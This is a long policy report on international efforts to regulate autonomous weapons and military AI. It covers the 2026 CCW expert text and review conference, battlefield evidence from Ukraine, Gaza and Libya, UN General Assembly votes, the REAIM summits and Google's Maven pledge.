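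The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with the law. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Israel wanted the change because, in its view, the original wording suggests that a person keeps controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel considers that designing the system, planning the mission and deciding to activate the weapon can be enough.

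Singapore raised a different objection to continuous control. A draft would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, and Singapore's delegate asked how this could work in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. This is a good argument against requiring a human to approve every shot, but the ICRC does not ask for that. It told the Group that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which a commander can often secure in advance by limiting where, when and at what the weapon may fire.

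Governments disagree about whether those limits are compulsory. The ICRC and Egypt said they were, according to the same United Nations transcript, and Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Panama argued that without human control nobody could say who was legally responsible for a war crime. Canada replied that the measures were not obligations that must all be met, and that they should vary with the situation. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

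All 128 parties have accepted the wording. Many of them read it as a duty, while several of the most important arms producers think it describes what they already do.

### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an operator is flying a small attack drone towards enemy lines when jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone's software lets it continue. Whether it is now an autonomous weapon depends on what the operator did before the link failed and on whose definition applies.

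| What the drone does next | US directive | ICRC definition | September 2026 text | China's 2018 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows and hits one tank that the operator had marked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Excluded | Outside |
| Picks one truck from a column that the operator had marked | Semi-autonomous | Arguable | Excluded, on the Chair's reading | Outside |
| Searches an area for anything that looks like a tank | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered | Outside, unless it also learns and evolves |
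| Searches an area for people | Autonomous | Autonomous, and to be banned | Covered | Outside, unless it also learns and evolves |

The US directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Group's exclusion uses nearly the same phrase, which is why the American and Geneva texts agree in the second row.

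The case in that row becomes more complicated the longer the drone flies after losing its link. A drone that loses its link 20 seconds before impact will almost certainly hit a truck from the right column. If it can circle for an hour, the column may have left and an aid convoy may have taken its place on the road. Brazil wanted the definition to refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and the Chair's draft of 31 August added words to that effect, aimed at weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets.

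India's wording, "designed to", would have mattered most for the drone in the third row. The manufacturer could have said that it designed the drone for a human pilot and added the search mode only for emergencies. Under the September text, that claim makes no difference because the drone is capable of searching.

A drone can be covered by the text and still be legal. A ten-minute search for tanks across an empty battlefield may satisfy every rule in the text, and the ICRC would probably allow it too. The same search near a village might break the rules if the software confuses tractors with tanks. Only the drone in the last row would be banned in all circumstances, and only if the ICRC's proposal became law.

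### What armies have done

Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera, a processor and target-recognition software, but it rarely shows whether the software or a pilot chose the target in a given attack. Most claims about autonomous weapons in war are therefore less well supported than they seem.

The best-documented practice is in Ukraine, and it matches the first row of the table. Both sides jam radio links heavily, so manufacturers sell modules with software that flies the drone the last few hundred metres after the pilot locks on to a vehicle. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army will not easily give up an advantage that large. But both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones on fibre-optic cable, which keeps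 the pilot in control to the end.

Evidence that drones in Ukraine find their own targets is thinner. The developer of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone had attacked targets it found itself, on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. Both claims are plausible, but the first comes from a company with a product to sell and the second from a country at war with Russia. Neither documents a particular attack in enough detail for an outsider to check.

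The clearest cases in the Middle East involve defensive systems. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Because they made the decision, the weapon was not acting autonomously in this case under most definitions, but human approval failed to catch the system's mistake.

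Israel's Lavender system raises a similar problem on a far larger scale. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* cited intelligence officers who said that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even by the officers' account, people chose the individuals and approved the strikes, so Lavender falls outside the September definition and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

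The most famous African case is from Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not identify a particular strike in which a drone chose its own target, or anyone killed by one, but news outlets around the world announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that an operator had to authorise each attack.

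Drones have killed large numbers of civilians in Sudan, and the deaths are well documented. Deen lists the African civil wars among the conflicts with a "growing deployment of autonomous weapons", but the claim that software selected the victims is only an assertion, since every attack he describes could equally have been carried out by a drone with a human pilot.

Armies widely use software to finish attacks that people have begun, and some probably let it find targets on a small scale. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than the one campaigners usually make. The September text excludes the first practice.

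### What the main producers allow themselves

A Pentagon directive from January 2023 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Sari (2026) compares its definition of these weapons with the Geneva drafts. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is an internal rule, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally.

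Russia told the Geneva parties in September 2026 that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for new bans or restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have significant humanitarian advantages. It calls human control important but has published nothing comparable to the American review procedure.

China sounds the most favourable to a ban, but the ban it has said it supports since 2018 would still let it build every drone in the table above. That ban would cover fully autonomous lethal weapons, which China defined by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns and evolves beyond what its makers expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. In September China welcomed the Group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" next step, without saying whether that should be a treaty.

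Israel opposes new law and wants the text to refer only to humanitarian law, because a broader reference to international law might bring in obligations from elsewhere, such as human rights treaties. Israel also has a long-standing commercial interest in autonomous weapons. Its state-owned aircraft company makes the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, and Israel has exported it to several countries, including China. The Harpy is autonomous under both the American and ICRC definitions, but even the ICRC's rules might permit it, since a radar is a military objective by nature.

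Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, counts the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new law argue that existing law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit, so the ICRC's first proposed ban would change little. They say the second, on targeting people, might do harm. Because a machine has no life of its own to protect, it could wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing, yet the ban would rule it out even if tests showed that it killed fewer civilians. Opponents also point out that general rules have outlasted many technologies, whereas a treaty that fixed the meaning of "autonomous" in 2026 might be out of date before enough states had ratified it. They add that the governments most likely to obey a treaty would be those that already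 review their weapons carefully.

Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules depend on someone making a judgement at the time of the attack. Under the law, an attacker must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a drone searches for six hours, the commander has to make that judgement at launch, about places and people nobody has yet seen. Stop Killer Robots argues that testing is of limited help, because realistic simulations can indicate how simple, deterministic systems will behave, but not complex ones.

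Existing law also differs from one country to another, so a government that relies on it to control such weapons has to explain which law it means. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey never joined it. When Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, accepted the September text, it reminded the Group that it is not a party to the Protocol and said it would conduct legal reviews only in line with its own obligations.

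Opponents of a treaty have the stronger argument about weapons that attack objects. Radars and missiles are easy to recognise, the law on attacking them is clear, and limits on time and area deal with most of the remaining risk. The case for new law seems much stronger for weapons that attack people. Whether a person may be attacked depends on what that person is doing and intends to do, which sensors detect poorly, and existing law does not set the level of certainty required before software treats someone as not surrendering. Machines might be more careful than soldiers, but this is untested, and the armies that could test it publish almost nothing.

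### Five tests for the line on autonomous weapons

States have agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, which they have not done for the nuclear red line. The text mostly describes the weapons, with a fairly precise definition, and restates existing law. States have not agreed on wording for the prohibition that would matter most.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready by August 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the draft. They include 66 of the convention's 128 parties, but not the main opponents.

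The consensus is too recent to show much about whether it will last. Turkey qualified its acceptance on the day of adoption, and in November the parties prolonged the talks without settling whether the result will be binding. Meanwhile, the war in Ukraine is pushing armies toward autonomous weapons, because drones that need no pilot become more useful as jamming improves.

Current military practice mostly complies with the September text, but only because the text prohibits so little. No army has publicly admitted to using a weapon that it would rule out. The ICRC's stricter proposal would prohibit any drone that searches for soldiers on its own, and reports from Ukraine suggest that such drones are feasible, if not already in use.

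A breach would be very hard to detect. A drone that follows a tank marked by a person and one that hunts for people on its own can have the same airframe, camera and processor, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. The drone's log would show who or what chose the target, but the log is usually destroyed with the drone, and the army that launched the drone would hold any copy.

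## How the Geneva weapons convention decided in November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference. They had to decide whether to start work on a new treaty based on the text that the Group of Governmental Experts had adopted in September.

### How the convention makes rules

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty. Its main text covers procedures such as joining and amendment, while the limits on weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may decline the rest. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the laser protocol, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). A CCW treaty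 on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol.

A new protocol has to get through four steps:

1. The parties give a group of experts a mandate, either at their annual meeting or at a review conference, which they hold about every five years.
2. The group writes a report. Its members are government delegations, but it can only recommend.
3. The parties decide whether to adopt a protocol, ask for more work or drop the subject.
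4. Each government chooses whether to join. The protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it.

The first three steps require consensus, so any party can stop a mandate, a report or a protocol. In practice, a single objection can also hold up the agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

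The parties began discussing autonomous weapons under a 2013 mandate for informal meetings, and created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament called this "a carefully crafted formula". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text without agreeing on its purpose.

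That mandate ended in 2026. If the review conference had agreed on nothing, the Group would have had no further work to do.

### The dispute over who may speak

The conference began with an argument about observers. By long practice, observers such as the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups may speak at CCW meetings but cannot block a decision.

Russia's objection was directed at the EU, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the Russian delegate's complaint that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" supports his reading.

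Russia had used the same tactic before. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers, so they held their whole annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will.

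On 12 and 13 November 2026, two meetings about the existing protocols on mines and explosive remnants ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". The slot would end if any party reported a breach. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany said it would "upend the powers" of the conference president, and Britain said the late slot implied that observers had nothing to add. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions although, like Russia, it opposed a treaty.

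Russia then blocked the agenda on the opening day of the review conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the existing protocols were working.

They discussed autonomous weapons anyway, partly behind closed doors. The dispute took up time and made the talks harder for outsiders to follow. It probably did not determine the result, because even before the conference opened, Russia and the United States had opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

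### What the parties wanted

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest plan in a paper dated 13 November. Under it, the Group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's meeting of parties. They argued that states should settle their remaining differences while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussion.

Only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. A slower proposal, for 15 days of meetings a year and a draft protocol in 2028, had clear majority support early in the week. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count of 98 supporting states at the midpoint of the conference. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to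 negotiating one, so some of the 98 had not firmly committed.

Support came from well beyond Europe and Latin America. In a paper, the Non-Aligned Movement and other states called for urgent work on a binding instrument, although India, a member of the movement, has opposed negotiations. Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided.

The larger European powers were not among the seven sponsors. Britain had proposed in 2022 that the Group write a document explaining how existing law applies. That year, France, Germany and five other European states proposed in a joint paper to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

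On 4 November the United States proposed a non-binding document as an alternative, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that governments could apply the document at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, but governments could also abandon a non-binding document just as quickly.

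Russia repeated its view that existing law is enough. According to Jurist, Russia referred to an earlier paper in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

On 29 October, before the conference, China abstained when the General Assembly's First Committee approved a draft urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against it.

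### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. It relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so its account of motives is less certain than its account of the wording.

| When | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet, except the one-year deadline |
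| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Any assurance that the talks would aim at a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, and develop further rules "where appropriate" | The expectation that the protocol would contain new rules |
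| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with no such presumption | The treaty form |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The promise that some of the content would be binding |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument | The word "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions |

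Thursday's and Friday's drafts also changed what a protocol would do. Codifying law means writing down rules that states already have to obey, while developing it means adding new ones. A protocol that only codified law would suit governments that think existing law is enough, but it might not include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

The "framework protocol" confused delegates because the CCW is itself a framework and its protocols are supposed to contain the specific rules. It lasted only a few hours.

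Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected a bargaining tactic. Blaming Moscow would let him refuse every compromise without having to defend the refusal.

Russia also reportedly objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

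Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" probably did less damage than dropping the word "protocol". In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty in 2024. Its mandate specified a "convention", whereas the Geneva wording was only "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

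The majority kept making concessions because it had more to lose if the talks failed. Without an agreement, the Group's mandate would have lapsed. Russia and the United States could accept that, but supporters of a treaty would have lost the only forum where they were discussing a text with both countries. They could have walked out and started talks elsewhere, but few were ready to do so at 3:30 in the morning. The attempt to agree on a negotiating mandate collapsed just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*.

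### What the mandate says

Under the final document, the Group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". As in 2023, the mandate leaves open what kind of instrument this will be. It is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The Group will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing.

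日本時事新聞 reports that the Group must then recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol". This recommendation also requires consensus.

The mandate goes further than the last one. In 2023 the parties asked only for elements that an instrument might contain, but now they want the instrument itself. They also formally endorsed the September text as its basis. The majority had proposed the 2028 deadline, and the United States had proposed the 10 days of meetings a year. The Group will therefore have 20 days to write the instrument, after spending 30 on the elements.

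| Date | What is due to happen |
|---|---|
| 1–5 March 2027 | First session of the Group |
| 30 August–3 September 2027 | Second session |
| 10–12 November 2027 | The Group's chair briefs the annual meeting of parties |
| 2028 | Ten more days of sessions, then a report and a recommendation on legal form to that year's meeting |
| 2031 | Eighth Review Conference |

The parties also agreed to add one full-time post to the convention's support unit. They put the cost of a 10-day round of meetings at $348,700, so money is not the reason the Group meets for so few days.

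If, by 2028, all parties but one want a protocol, the remaining party can keep the recommendation out of the Group's report, or object later when the meeting of parties considers adopting the text. The most likely compromise would then be another extension. If that lasted until the next review conference, the talks would be on the timetable that the United States proposed in 2026.

### Is a binding treaty still possible?

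Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while accepting that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report on the ABC News site. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Nakamitsu as saying in September that the Group's report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". The new mandate is consistent with that view, because it names a binding protocol as a possible result. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

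Campaigners were much more negative. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, pointed out that this would be the fourteenth year of talk. Løvold concluded that states wanting to protect people from AI weapons will have to pursue rules elsewhere.

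The ICRC took a position closer to the campaigners'. It regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" negotiating mandate, but said the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

The hopeful reading is right that the parties could adopt a protocol in 2028 without first agreeing on another mandate. States that refuse the word "negotiate" sometimes accept a finished text they helped write. They might also accept a mixed result, such as a short protocol restating existing law with non-binding guidance attached.

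But a binding result would require both Russia and the United States to change position, and the timetable makes this unlikely. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the administration that asked for a non-binding document will probably still be in office when the parties decide. If the war in Ukraine continues, it will give Russia further reasons to avoid restrictions. A non-binding instrument in 2028 seems more likely than a protocol. Guterres and the campaigners would consider that a failure, but it would meet the standard the United States set for the talks. A further extension is also quite possible.

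### Does consensus make rules stronger?

Defenders of consensus argue that a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the states that matter. Japan made a similar argument to the UN in 2024, saying that in a severe security environment, rules would be effective only if all the relevant states took part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 explains that a protocol without North Korea, Russia, China and the United States would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

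This is a serious worry for a country in Japan's position, but the CCW's consensus rule does not solve it. North Korea has never joined the CCW, so nothing the parties agree can bind it. States that have joined can still stay out of any new protocol, so if the CCW adopted protocols by majority vote, Russia and the United States would take on new legal obligations only if they chose to.

They would, however, lose the ability that consensus gives them, at least in this forum, to stop others from making a rule. Such a rule might influence their allies, their arms customers and eventually customary law, which is presumably why they care about a protocol they could decline to join.

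Defenders of consensus argue more convincingly that it improves the text. States that can outvote the big arms producers have little reason to write rules those producers might one day accept, but under consensus they have to take the producers' views into account. The September text is some evidence for this, because it defines autonomous weapons in a way that Russia, the United States and the ICRC can all use in the same discussion. But getting the producers to agree meant giving up most of the provisions that would have changed what they may do, which weakens the argument.

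The argument about military powers also does not justify letting one state hold up an agenda. Russia's quarrel with the EU was about Ukraine, and any of the other 127 parties, even one with no drones, could have blocked the meeting in the same way. Many international forums settle questions of procedure by majority vote. The CCW could do the same and keep consensus for protocols, but its parties would first have to agree to the change by consensus.

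A treaty could limit the number of future buyers and suppliers of autonomous weapons even if Russia and the United States stayed outside it. If a weapon is so expensive that only a few countries can build it, a treaty without those countries would achieve very little, but drones are far cheaper. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said in September that autonomous weapons technologies are "becoming more accessible" and that their effects will reach beyond a few advanced states. A treaty without Russia and the United States would still do little about the weapons in use in Ukraine today.

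The defenders of consensus are mostly right about present wars, because no treaty will restrain an army whose government rejects it. Their argument is much weaker when it comes to the spread of these weapons to other countries, where waiting for agreement does real harm.

Some supporters of a treaty no longer want to wait for the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside it, like those that produced the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Governments could start one while still attending the Group's sessions. This might help them in those sessions, because Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty drafted elsewhere and would have more reason to accept a CCW treaty, which they could still influence.

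## Non-binding limits on military AI: Assembly votes, state declarations and company terms

No single government can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. Supporters of limits on military AI have won large majorities there every year since 2023, but these votes have created no legal obligations.

### What the Assembly can do

Only the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind states, as Computer Weekly points out, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto them. The Council held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. South Korea, which convened the 2025 debate, did not seek a decision, according to Bruun and colleagues.

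The Assembly can record the majority's position, order reports, call meetings and open treaty negotiations. In 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. 31 member states submitted views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons earlier that year. Governments seem to have thought much less about these other uses.

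Meetings called by the Assembly can also cover matters the CCW mostly leaves out. At consultations in New York in May 2025, delegates discussed police use of autonomous weapons and the risk of armed groups acquiring them.

The Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote after a few states have blocked it elsewhere. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and never joined, so the treaty doesn't bind it. The Assembly could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, but in 2025 most governments still preferred to leave the subject to the CCW.

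### The votes since 2023

Austria has led the resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a separate series on military AI in general.

| Subject and vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Governments' views and a report by the Secretary-General |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Two days of consultations in New York |
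| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | That the CCW's parties complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Includes Russia and the United States | Includes China | That the CCW's parties move to negotiations |
| Military AI, Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Governments' views and a report by the Secretary-General |
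| Military AI, Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |

Small differences between these totals mean little, because delegations often miss votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the full Assembly in 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In 2023, support fell from 164 votes in committee to 152 in the full Assembly.

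The 163 votes in October 2026 are therefore best compared with the previous year's committee vote, which Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Support rose by seven votes, although the request had become more demanding since 2023, when the Assembly asked only for a report.

The weakness of the 2026 draft was that it left the decision to the CCW, where the two most powerful states that had voted against the draft could refuse their consent to negotiations. They did so in Geneva three weeks later.

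Some governments changed their votes on autonomous weapons in ways that the totals do not show. India voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list India among the opponents or abstainers in 2025, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

Ukraine and five eastern NATO members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) abstained in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025. China has abstained every time, which fits its position of supporting a ban in principle while defining the banned weapons very narrowly.

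### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted for both resolutions in 2024 and against both in 2025. Changes in wording alone might explain the switch. This is plausible for the autonomous weapons resolution, because the 2025 text mentioned future negotiations, which the United States did not want.

It is a poor explanation for the vote on military AI. The main addition to that text was three days of informal talks, and the Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. The 66 co-sponsors included Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia, so the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing a modest proposal from its allies.

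The US delegation said it objected to global governance of AI as such. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the delegation regarded decisions at the UN about the future of AI as a gross violation of national sovereignty. In 2026, the United States gave similar reasons for opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations by consensus. The Commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

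Bruun and colleagues are more cautious, listing rising international tensions and objections to particular wording as well as the change of administration. But the change of administration probably mattered most, because the United States also turned against a text that contained almost no demands.

Few governments followed the United States. Israel moved from abstaining on the autonomous weapons resolution to voting against it, and Argentina abstained on both 2025 resolutions. The majorities stayed about as large as before, but they no longer included the United States, which has the most advanced military AI.

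### The June 2026 exchanges

The informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States stayed away. According to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026), Israel and most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part.

Much of the discussion was about software that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Other systems recommend courses of action to commanders. Such software falls outside the definition that the CCW's experts adopted in September if people choose the specific targets. But many participants feared that the software would speed up decisions and leave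 little time for human judgement.

Participants considered a binding ban on AI in targeting, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but did not agree on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, though most participants wanted further talks.

Most states favoured a permanent UN process open to every country, according to Just Security. Many suggested an open-ended working group, and several wanted it to focus on specific subjects such as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to prevent misunderstandings between rivals. China supported a new process and accused the United States, which did not attend, of supervising its AI companies too weakly.

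Russia was willing to join a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed the Disarmament Commission as the venue. Just Security suspects this proposal was mischievous, because American opposition had just kept the commission from meeting formally.

Joris and colleagues criticise the exchanges for treating military AI as separate from the rest of AI governance. Delegates had one hour to discuss existing and proposed rules. They discussed the law of war at length but said little about human rights law, although an army may build its target lists from biometric records and mass surveillance data collected long before a war. The right to privacy applies when a state collects such data, however it later uses them. Delegates also paid little attention to companies, even though companies supply the models, the cloud computing and much of the maintenance.

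The participants left the next step to the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. South Korea's ambassador suggested that governments use the months before then to prepare proposals. The timing was awkward because the First Committee would vote in October and November, before anyone knew whether the CCW's expert group would continue.

That group now has a mandate until 2028. Sponsors of a working group on military AI could leave autonomous weapons to the existing group and concentrate on targeting and decision-support software, which has no forum of its own. Just Security warns that states of all sizes already struggle to engage properly with the UN's many working groups on subjects such as cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

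Just Security also suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part. The rule looks like a poor choice, because Just Security considers it almost certain that the current US administration would not engage directly. The other states would therefore be giving Russia a veto without gaining US participation. Russia would probably attend under majority voting anyway, if only to resist proposals it disliked.

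### Declarations that governments can stop supporting

The United States once had its own alternative to UN rules, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented in February 2023. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a revised version, including the United States but not China or Russia. Endorsing governments promise to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems throughout their service life, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

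None of these promises rules out any particular use of AI. A government could endorse the declaration and still build a drone that searches for soldiers on its own, as long as it tested the drone properly and complied with the law of war.

The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security, even though the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states. It did so without a vote or a formal withdrawal. Unless another government takes over, the other 57 states have no leader to organise meetings about putting the text into practice.

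The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, have lost support in a way that is easier to measure.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 of 96 attending | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

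The Hague document was easy to endorse because it mainly called for governments to keep discussing responsible use. The Seoul document repeated the American, British and French promise of human control over actions "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, although it accepted the narrower Lima sentence two months later. No public evidence shows that China declined because of the nuclear wording.

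The 2026 document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for the use of AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. These are close to what the United States asked other countries to endorse in 2023. Attendees told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign.

That may be only part of the explanation. Because the number of endorsing states fell by 26, many countries besides the United States must have declined to sign. Some may have found the text too detailed, or seen less reason to sign when neither of the two leading AI powers would.

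The summits are still useful, in part because companies and academics attend alongside officials. The UN process is more formal and includes more states, according to Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Russia, which the organisers have not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, calls the summits "destructive". Kenya will host the next one in Nairobi in April 2027, which could bring more African governments into contact with the companies whose systems they may buy.

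### Google's pledge on weapons

Companies can refuse uses that no treaty forbids. Google did so in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It decided not to renew its contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

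The pledge kept Google out of some work, but other companies took over Maven, which grew into the targeting system that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

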